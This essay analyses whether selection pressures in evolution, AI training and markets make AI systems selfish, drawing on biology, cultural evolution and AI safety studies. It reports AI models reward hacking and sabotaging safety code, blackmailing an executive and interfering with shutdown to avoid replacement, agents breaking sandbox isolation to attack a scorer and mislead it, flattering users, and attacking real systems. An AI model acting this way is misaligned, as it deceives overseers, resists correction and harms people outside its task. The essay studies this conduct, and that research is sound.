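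Muir, Bijma and Schinckel write that group selection works best when groups are small, their members are closely related and seldom move between groups, and failed groups leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Many biologists think these conditions are rarely met in nature. Companies could easily meet some of them, since they can delete an entire team of AI agents and replace it with exact copies of a better one. But if companies also buy individual agents from each other based on each agent's own record, an agent that did well by exploiting its team can spread to other teams.

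A group can also contain both people and AI systems, as in a hospital ward where doctors work with diagnostic agents. Hendrycks thinks such groups will lose.

### Kindness inside, hostility outside

Hendrycks accepts that group selection can produce cooperation, but expects "in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness". Chimpanzees help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy. He thinks AI systems will tend to treat one another as members of their group and people as outsiders. Kin selection would add nepotism, since AI systems are far more like each other than like us. He remarks that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

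He is right that cooperation among AI systems need not benefit people. An AI system can be unselfish towards other AI systems and still be selfish towards people. If sharing code in Company A also harmed the company's customers, the calculation above would not change, because it does not include them. Pricing agents that reliably keep agreements with one another could form a cartel, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were cooperating.

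Group selection favours hostility to outsiders only if a group can gain by harming them. Muir's hens became gentler with their cage mates, but the experiment did not select for aggression towards other cages, because a cage succeeded by surviving and laying eggs, and its hens could not reach the neighbours. Chimpanzees can reach neighbouring groups and take their territory. Hendrycks is right that group selection strengthens competition between groups, but groups can compete by being more productive. A team of AI agents that can profit by sabotaging rivals is like the chimpanzees, while one that can win contracts only by doing good work is closer to the hens. Laws against sabotage can therefore change what group selection favours, if people can enforce them.

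People may be neither members of a successful group nor its rivals. If so, they have more to fear from the group's indifference than from its hostility, as when a factory pollutes a river because none of its customers live downstream.

Hendrycks argues that mixed groups of humans and AI systems will lose to groups made up entirely of AI systems "unless humans add value". Suppose a team of AI agents produces 100 units of work, a person working with helpful agents produces 110, and a person working with agents that ignore them produces 90. Selection among teams then favours agents that work well with people. If progress in AI raises the AI-only team's output to 120 and the other teams' output stays the same, the AI-only team will win even against the mixed team with helpful agents.

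But the value that people add depends on what the selection rewards, which need not be output. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with bacteria that illustrates this. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 wells with equal mixtures of two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, though the green cells grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half the wells and started two new ones from each of the rest, with about 100 cells per new well. When they chose the surviving wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived.

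At the start, the red cells did nothing for the green ones. The red cells survived because the researchers let only balanced mixtures reproduce. A regulator could similarly license only medical teams in which a doctor makes the final decision, even if AI systems did better alone. But the researchers controlled every well. If another laboratory had grown the same mixture without the rule, the green cells would have taken over there. Likewise, a country that insists on mixed teams can protect them only from competitors it can keep out or persuade to adopt the same rule.

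Selecting mixed teams also protects people only to the extent that the selection criteria include how they fare. Muir selected hens for survival as well as egg production. A company that selected teams on profit alone might favour agents that exhausted their human colleagues, if those colleagues were cheap to replace.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Evolution has sometimes joined the members of a group so closely that they became a single individual. Genes combined into chromosomes, single cells into multicellular organisms, and two kinds of microbe into the complex cell from which plants and animals descend. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing dependence could eventually join people and AI in the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes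 one possible future in which people would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

Selection could act on such combinations as units only if they themselves met Lewontin's conditions. Rainey's 2023 paper proposes a simple way to bring this about, which is a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. A program that could spread only through its owner's children would gain nothing by reducing the number of children the owner had.

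This arrangement would align the program with its owner's reproduction, but not necessarily with her wellbeing. A program that persuaded its owner to have six children would leave more copies than one that helped her lead the life she wanted.

Present AI systems do not work like this. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes AI that reproduces and forms partnerships with people, AI that children inherit, and AI that persists and influences human evolution without reproducing. He puts today's large language models broadly in the last category. A company's update changes its assistant for every family, which removes differences that selection between families could act on. A human generation is also so long that a parent's device would be obsolete before a child inherited it.

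Businesses could become evolutionary individuals much sooner. Rainey points out that they vary and compete but do not usually reproduce. If a firm could store its routines, knowledge, training methods and decision-making in a portable AI system, it could copy that system to a new site, recruit people there and produce a close copy of itself. Markets would then select combinations of business and AI. Rainey expects these firms to hire and keep staff according to how well they follow the AI system's routines.

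Even if mixed groups prevail, the people in them may have little control. Two microbes combined to form the complex cell. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. This could happen even if the combination of people and AI had no desires of its own. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) treats what would make such an evolutionary individual a cognitive one as a further question.

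Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute that the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. The history of life supports his claim that the change would not be anomalous. Whether it would be threatening depends partly on how much autonomy people would lose and how much they value autonomy compared with stability.

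## What training rewards inside AI companies

During training, an AI company can change how a model behaves thousands of times before releasing it, whereas Muir had to wait for chicks to hatch before he could choose among them. A simple form of training follows an equation that biologists use for natural selection. But in training, the competitors are behaviours within a single model, and reward makes a behaviour more common. Whether training makes AI selfish therefore depends on which behaviours companies reward and which motives lie behind those behaviours.

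### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining therefore favours whatever improves prediction. If a robot refuses to be switched off in 5 per cent of the stories that begin in a certain way, the model predicts best by giving that continuation a probability of 5 per cent.

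Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values as well as knowledge from their training text. If so, they can also absorb human vices, and the desire to live that so many characters in that text have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists human data and competition as two separate sources of undesirable dispositions. A model could learn to talk like someone afraid of death even if fear never helped any of its predecessors survive.

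Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, such as answers the developers would like an assistant to give. It favours outputs that resemble those examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward, from human raters, a second model that predicts their ratings, or an automatic test. The algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If something occurs 5 per cent of the time in the text, pretraining teaches the model to produce it 5 per cent of the time, but reinforcement learning keeps pushing the best-scoring behaviour towards 100 per cent.

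### How reward makes a behaviour grow

Suppose a coding model can respond to a failing program in several ways. It gives each behaviour i a number θᵢ, and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Let rᵢ be the reward for behaviour i, and let r̄ = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ be the average reward. Training changes the θs so as to raise r̄. Differentiating shows how much a small increase in θᵢ raises it:

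∂r̄/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The ordinary policy gradient changes each θ in proportion to this slope. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far it shifts the probabilities, not by how far it shifts the θs. To do this, it chooses the changes in θ that solve

Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ (dθⱼ/dt) = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where F is the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax, Fᵢⱼ is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) when i and j are the same and −πᵢπⱼ when they differ. One solution is dθᵢ/dt = rᵢ − r̄. Substituting it into the left side gives πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − πᵢΣⱼπⱼ(rⱼ − r̄), and the last sum is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The other solutions add the same constant to every θ, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

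The softmax also implies that dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(dθᵢ/dt − Σⱼπⱼ dθⱼ/dt). Inserting the solution gives

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation. In biology, π is a type's share of the population and r is its fitness. In training, π is the probability of a behaviour and r is its reward. The probability grows at a rate equal to the behaviour's reward minus the average reward.

For example, a model given a program to fix usually tries to fix it, sometimes asks for help, and occasionally cheats by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The scorer cannot distinguish this cheating from a real fix.

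| Behaviour | Reward | Growth rate at first | Share at first | After 7 units of training | After 14 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the program | 0.6 | +0.04 | 80% | 49% | 6% |
| Cheat | 1.0 | +0.44 | 5% | 50% | 94% |
| Ask for help | 0.2 | −0.36 | 15% | 1% | 0% |

A behaviour's "fitness" here is the score it receives, and the model's survival is not part of that calculation. Training would strengthen a tendency to copy its own weights to another computer only if doing so raised the score, and it would strengthen a tendency to shut down promptly on request if the developers rewarded that.

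Actual training differs from the replicator equation in important ways. Under the ordinary gradient, a common behaviour has an advantage over a rare one. In the example, fixing the program would at first grow by 1.3 per cent per unit of training and cheating by only 0.3 per cent, although cheating earns more reward. Training also rewards only behaviour that the model tries. A model that cheats on average once in a million attempts has only a 1 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 10,000. Finally, a large model uses the same weights for many purposes, so rewarding a behaviour in one setting can change how the model behaves in others, an effect the replicator equation leaves out.

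### One reward, many motives

We can know which behaviour training rewards without knowing why the model does it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which "cognitive patterns" training would strengthen. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the AI that influences its actions, and it gains influence if the behaviour it leads to causes it to be selected. A motivation is a pattern that favours whatever actions seem likely to bring about a particular result. They use the word to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains a distinct part for each motive.

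Consider four coding assistants with different motives. As long as the tests are correct, all four write working code and earn the same reward. They come apart in other situations:

| What the assistant wants | A test is wrong but still counts | It has a chance to gain lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| To do what the user intends | Reports the mistake | Declines, unless the user wants it |
| To pass tests | Satisfies the test | Ignores it, unless it helps to pass tests |
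| To receive reward | Satisfies the test | Takes it only if it brings reward |
| To bring about some distant result | Satisfies the test | Takes it |

Mallen and Shlegeris call the assistant in the bottom row a schemer. Suppose it wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. It earns reward during training so that its motives will still guide the model after release, when it can make more paperclips. They call an AI a fitness-seeker if it wants reward or something else closely tied to its own selection. A third possibility is a "kludge", a patchwork of narrower motives and habits that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

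Few of these motives are selfish. The schemer wants power only as a means, and its goal could even be generous. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, has schemed on behalf of animal welfare. An AI that wants reward is more like an addict than someone seeking power. The selfish AI is a fitness-seeker that wants influence for its own sake, and it competes with all the others for the same reward.

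Flawed scoring puts the motive that developers intend at a disadvantage. In the table, the assistant that reports a mistaken test gets less reward than the other three. But training stops before the best-rewarded motives have displaced all the others, and Mallen and Shlegeris think much of today's models' behaviour still comes from pretraining. Many models probably never learn some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

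Other considerations could make some equally rewarded motives more likely than others. Nearly all of the many possible long-term goals would lead to scheming, so many of the possible outcomes of training are schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its long-term goal, and training may favour motives that lead to the same action with less reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris don't quantify these considerations, so their model is more useful for listing possible motives than for ranking them.

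Reward can change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. If an assistant that wants to please its developers keeps losing reward for refusing to cheat on a faulty test, it may conclude that they want it to cheat. Convincing it that they don't would then stop the cheating, but would not stop an assistant that cheats because it wants reward.

Human evolution also produced motives that differ from fitness. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that selection made our ancestors care a lot about getting enough food, and that hunger is now fairly easy to satisfy. By analogy, an AI with an unintended but modest want need not be dangerous unless its developers leave it no way to satisfy that want without escaping their control.

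### Flattery and cheating

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with some users had gone well, although a few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

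This is a good example of selfish behaviour without any sign of a selfish goal, such as wanting to be popular or to stay in service. Flattery became more common because users rewarded it, even though it was bad for them. The result depended on what the evaluators liked, as in Harris's model, where deception is an advantage only if evaluators reward it. OpenAI could therefore reverse the change by restoring the earlier version.

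Cheating on tests has a similar origin, but it is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. According to the *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, systems that cheated in its evaluations knew that users did not want this and cheated anyway.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in real training environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as the replicator equation would predict. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the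 work in 12 per cent of runs.

The researchers then repeated the training with instructions that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated nearly all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewarded behaviour was the same both times, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. One interpretation is that rewarding a model for breaking rules brings out a rule-breaking character it learned in pretraining, while rewarding it for permitted shortcuts does not.

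The results support the worry that a small flaw in scoring can have large effects. They do not show that the model acquired a goal of self-preservation. The sabotage earned no reward, so it is also poor evidence that the model was seeking reward. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model from Anthropic's research that cheated in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation as an example of motives that depend on context.

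### Tests of self-preservation

Some experiments have threatened models with replacement or shutdown. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

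If a person used blackmail to keep a job, we would call it selfish. The usual objection, which Boudry makes about similar cases, is that the model was completing a story. The affair, the deadline and the lack of other options all point towards blackmail, and a model trained on fiction might write the expected next scene.

One result seems to count against this objection. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. If the model had been knowingly playing a role, it should have blackmailed him at least as often when it said it was being tested. But a character in a story would also say that the situation was real, and the experimenters did not control which statement the model made. The objection therefore remains plausible, but an agent that plays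 a blackmailer with access to real email still does real harm.

A simpler experiment separates survival from task completion. Palisade Research (2025) gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) told the model that it must allow the shutdown even if this left problems unfinished, and it stopped interfering.

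This is what we would expect if o3 was trying to finish its work. A model that valued its survival above all would have had the same reason to resist whatever its instructions were. The wording may also have made o3 put obedience ahead of survival, so the experiment does not rule out a weak preference for staying on. But it does show that a strong commitment to a task can easily look like a desire to survive.

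### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were doing hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

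The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
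| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include survival. Even the agents' interest in infrastructure seems to have been a means of passing the exercises. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and some tried to mislead it about this.

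These agents pursued a passing score, often while acknowledging that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Had they wanted only what their users intended, they would have reported that the exercise was impossible. Their behavior fits a desire for reward, a desire to complete the task as scored, or a habit, learned in training, of trying every available route. The records do not show which, but they suggest that the desire to do what users intended was too weak to stop most of the agents.

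Many agents also risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. One that still had a large budget for its task concluded that its prospects were already poor and wrote "Sacrifice rational". This is the opposite of self-preservation, at least for an individual run. An evolutionary biologist might see kin selection, since most of the agents were copies of one model. METR mentions a more direct explanation from a researcher, who said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Rewarding teamwork would produce such behaviour without selection among relatives.

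The agents' scruples were also uneven. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords and later a way to extract data from the company's servers. Yet it vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to get around security. An agent that pursued only power or reward would have had little reason to object to the email. A mix of motives and rules learned in different settings explains the behavior better.

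The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents, and found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. But market competition cannot have selected the main model directly, because it never had customers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

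### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's models also attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic said the models had acted under a false belief. It withdrew this explanation in an assessment published that September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed.

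In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite good evidence to the contrary. The investigators restarted it from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

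Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its main fault was failing to ask whether the exercise covered the company.

Anthropic judged the models reckless and found that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. It found no attempts to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the exercises. Some models had tried to stop the task. On this evidence, the models were pursuing their tasks in misdirected ways, not acting selfishly. But Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has given METR broad access to investigate the same cases.

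The investigators found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on. If the reward had selected for it over the alternatives, it should have. It may have come from pretraining, or from something that training rewarded elsewhere and that spread through the shared weights. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

### Competition or developers' choices

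The leading AI companies' models do not cheat at similar rates, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. These companies all compete for customers, staff and investment, so the rates should be roughly similar if competition alone determined them. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that has to free up space in a shared store of files and deletes one that another team is using. Some of the other rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

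| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both face competition. The rates for Google's two models differ almost eightfold. Something more specific than competition must explain these gaps, and training is the obvious candidate.

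The table cannot prove it, because the models also differ in size, age and ability. A more capable model may cheat less because it can do the job honestly more often. Competition could also act through developers' choices, for example if a company that is behind spends less on finding flaws in its scoring. Selection between released models, which depends on what buyers notice, is another influence.

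Other evidence points towards training. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks and says nobody had prompted them to cheat. According to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), the models attempted to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, and the institute concluded that cheating depends largely on training methods and not only on ability. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models, the opposite of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table. The models and tasks were different, so this does not show that OpenAI improved, but it suggests that a company's place in such rankings is not fixed.

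Experiments that change the training are more convincing than comparisons between finished products. When Anthropic added more reinforcement learning environments designed to teach good conduct, biased reasoning fell on a test not used in training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers can evidently greatly reduce such behaviour while they compete, though 30 per cent is still far too high for an agent with access to real systems.

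### What a selfish goal would look like

If a model had its own survival as an ultimate goal, we would expect it to give up other things to survive. We would expect it to resist replacement even when it has no task to finish, when its instructions clearly permit the replacement, and when the setting does not resemble a story about a rogue machine. We would also expect it to resist across many kinds of work, even when doing so lowers its score. No experiment described here found this combination of behaviors.

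The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the model's self. The agents at Hugging Face that gave up their own runs lost nothing stored in their weights, so their sacrifices do not show that they would have accepted the model's deletion. A better test would have a model choose between completing a task it values and preserving its weights, and would vary the task to see whether the preference for its weights persisted.

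Mallen and Shlegeris describe another way to tell motives apart. Developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that wants reward should accept, even though its developers will then try to train the tendency out of it. A model that wants lasting influence should refuse, as should one that wants to behave well, so developers would need further tests to distinguish those two.

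Researchers could also track self-preservation through training, as Anthropic did with biased reasoning. If self-preservation became more common during reinforcement learning, they could look for the rewards responsible. If it was already present after pretraining and stayed constant, imitation would be the more likely source. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to investigate serious incidents by asking which motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

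Even a complete account of training might not be enough to predict an AI's later goals. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this model leaves out the effects of reflection. An AI that thinks for a long time about its goals might revise them, as people sometimes do, and the rewards used in its training would then predict its goals less well.

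## How AI traits spread through markets, copying and users

A trait can become common among AI systems even if the system that first had it disappears, because companies copy each other's features and train new models on text from old ones. Languages, recipes and religions also spread by learning and choice. The theory of cultural evolution studies how this happens, so it is a useful check on forecasts that treat AI traits like genes.

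### How culture spreads traits

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out much of this theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Guided variation occurs when people improve on what they have learned and pass on the improved version. Biased transmission occurs when people choose what or whom to copy. A cook might copy a recipe because it tastes good, a successful restaurant uses it, a famous chef recommends it or everyone else makes it. Copying it from a cook of her own generation is horizontal transmission.

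Guided variation, like the inherited learning in Lo and Zhao's simulation, can spread a rare trait much faster than copying can. Suppose 1 per cent of AI companies use a new safety check. If a tenth of the others work it out themselves each year, 10.9 per cent will use it after one year. In a simple model of biased copying, the share p grows each year by Bp(1 − p), where B is the strength of the preference for the trait. If B is 0.1, the share after one year is only 1.1 per cent, because there are so few companies to copy.

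*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) draws a similar distinction between people favouring some variants over others and people changing variants in a particular direction. In the Price equation, the selection term covers the favouring and the transmission term covers the changing.

Culture can spread traits that harm their carriers. A gene that leads people to have fewer children tends to die out, but a belief with the same effect can spread if the people who hold it become teachers or celebrities whom others copy. The Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes Richerson and Boyd calling the collapse of fertility in modern societies a spectacular maladaptation. They mean that it is bad for genetic fitness, though the people concerned may be happier. They also describe an experiment in which subjects were as likely to adopt the opinions of an expert on the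 Ming dynasty as those of an expert on activism.

Culture can also spread norms that restrain selfishness. In cultural group selection, groups whose rules make members cooperate outcompete other groups. This process requires lasting differences between groups, which culture may preserve better than genes do. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* explains that migrants bring their genes with them but may adopt their new group's practices.

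Copying the majority helps to keep groups different. In Boyd and Richerson's model, it changes the share of people with a trait, p, by Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1), where D is the strength of conformity. If D is 0.5, a practice rises from 60 to 62.4 per cent in a town where most people follow it, but falls from 40 to 37.6 per cent in a town where most people don't. *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) starts from the observation that genetically similar people in similar environments often behave very differently.

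Punishment can also preserve a rule, good or bad, because people will usually follow it if the punishment outweighs what they would gain by breaking it. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* recounts that when Boyd and Richerson modelled people who punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them, any behaviour could become stable. Competition between groups would then have to select the cooperative rules.

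Critics doubt that people are so compliant. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, argues that people seem to evaluate norms and reshape them in their own interests. Conformity can even prevent helpful behaviour from spreading, according to *Why humans might help strangers*. Under the formula above, a helpful practice that 10 per cent of people follow falls to 6.4 per cent.

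### How AI developers copy

Developers do something like guided variation when they correct a fault and build the next model on the corrected version. They also copy their rivals. Hendrycks mentions the companies that imitated TikTok's addictive short videos, and Microsoft, which gave up on Internet Explorer and built Edge on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

Companies that copy a successful rival can spread harmful traits that did nothing to cause its success. Suppose a company skips a month of safety tests and then releases a very popular coding agent. Rivals who don't know why it is popular may copy its release schedule along with its features. If they do, skipping the tests becomes common even though selection never favoured it.

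Prestige can also spread restraint. *The Big Man Mechanism* models followers who copy a leader's behaviour with probability p. In a large group, the chance that two followers share a trait because of the leader approaches p², or about 36 per cent if p is 0.6. This probability acts like relatedness in Hamilton's rule. A widely admired laboratory could spread careful testing in this way, but the effect is much smaller if followers go along with the leader without adopting the behaviour as their own.

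Distillation is a more direct form of copying. Developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They can use the teacher's text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information. The company that owns the teacher can use both, but a rival with access only to a chatbot usually gets just the text.

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can also use both, and its developer cannot recall it. Text written by closed models also ends up on the internet, where it may enter the training data of models from many companies. Retiring a model therefore does not necessarily remove its traits from later models.

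### Traits hidden in training data

Developers can remove unwanted behaviour from training data, but some traits pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer containing more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student sometimes answers "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

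Traits other than pet preferences can also pass in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues made a teacher model cheat in every game of chess against a program it could not beat honestly. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model without this training. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

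The original explanation was that teacher and student start from the same weights, so training the student on the teacher's outputs pushes it in the teacher's direction. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that shared weights are not essential. They compared small models that differed in known ways and counted a run as successful if the student's new preference was stronger than in any control student:

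| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Results from larger models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats led another Qwen model to name cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few per cent. Ordinary text seems to transfer preferences between model families more easily than numbers do.

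The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues gave a Qwen student a preference for wolves, which it expressed in 50.4 per cent of answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions, it expressed the preference in 12.9 per cent, not far above the original 8.9 per cent. The team found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

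Subliminal learning makes inheritance less visible, which matters for anyone trying to breed a trait out. It does not favour selfishness, since a teacher could presumably pass on honesty in the same way. The student also picks up only part of the trait, so the trait may need selection to persist. In the chess experiment, the student acquired about 53 per cent of the teacher's excess cheating. If each student taught another and the same fraction passed on each time, the third student would cheat in about 24 per cent of games, not far above the model's original rate.

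### Generations of agents

The Donor Game tests whether people will help others with a good reputation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play it over ten generations. Twelve agents took turns giving away some of their resources, and the experimenters doubled each gift. The richest half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while GPT-4o agents became increasingly distrustful. The rules were the same for both, so the outcome depended on the model as well as on selection.

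Those models are now obsolete, and the experiment had no comparison group without selection, so the new strategies might have changed only because of how each model rewrote what it had seen. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues added such a group in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and asked them to solve hard arithmetic problems. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose instructions were a rewritten version of a more profitable agent's.

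In two markets, each answer earned 100 units of currency. The first market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to make a profit. The second had no fines but charged one unit for each token of output. A third group had no payments, and the experimenters removed agents from it at random.

| Market | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
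|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% |
| No selection | 38% | 67% |

The agents in the token market became worse at arithmetic because they stopped writing out their working. Some of the evolved instructions included the line "Silence is mandatory". When instructions were rewritten without selection, accuracy rose somewhat, though possibly by chance, so rewriting probably did not cause the collapse.

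Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, because the agents survived by giving useless answers. But the agents weren't trying to survive. They had no memory, and the experimenters never told them about payments or bankruptcy. The result is the clearest experimental support for the claim that selection can make harmful behaviour common without selfish motives. It is also evidence that competition alone predicts little, because a different payment rule produced accurate agents. In the token market, agents kept earning payments for answers that were 90 per cent wrong, which few customers would buy if they could check them.

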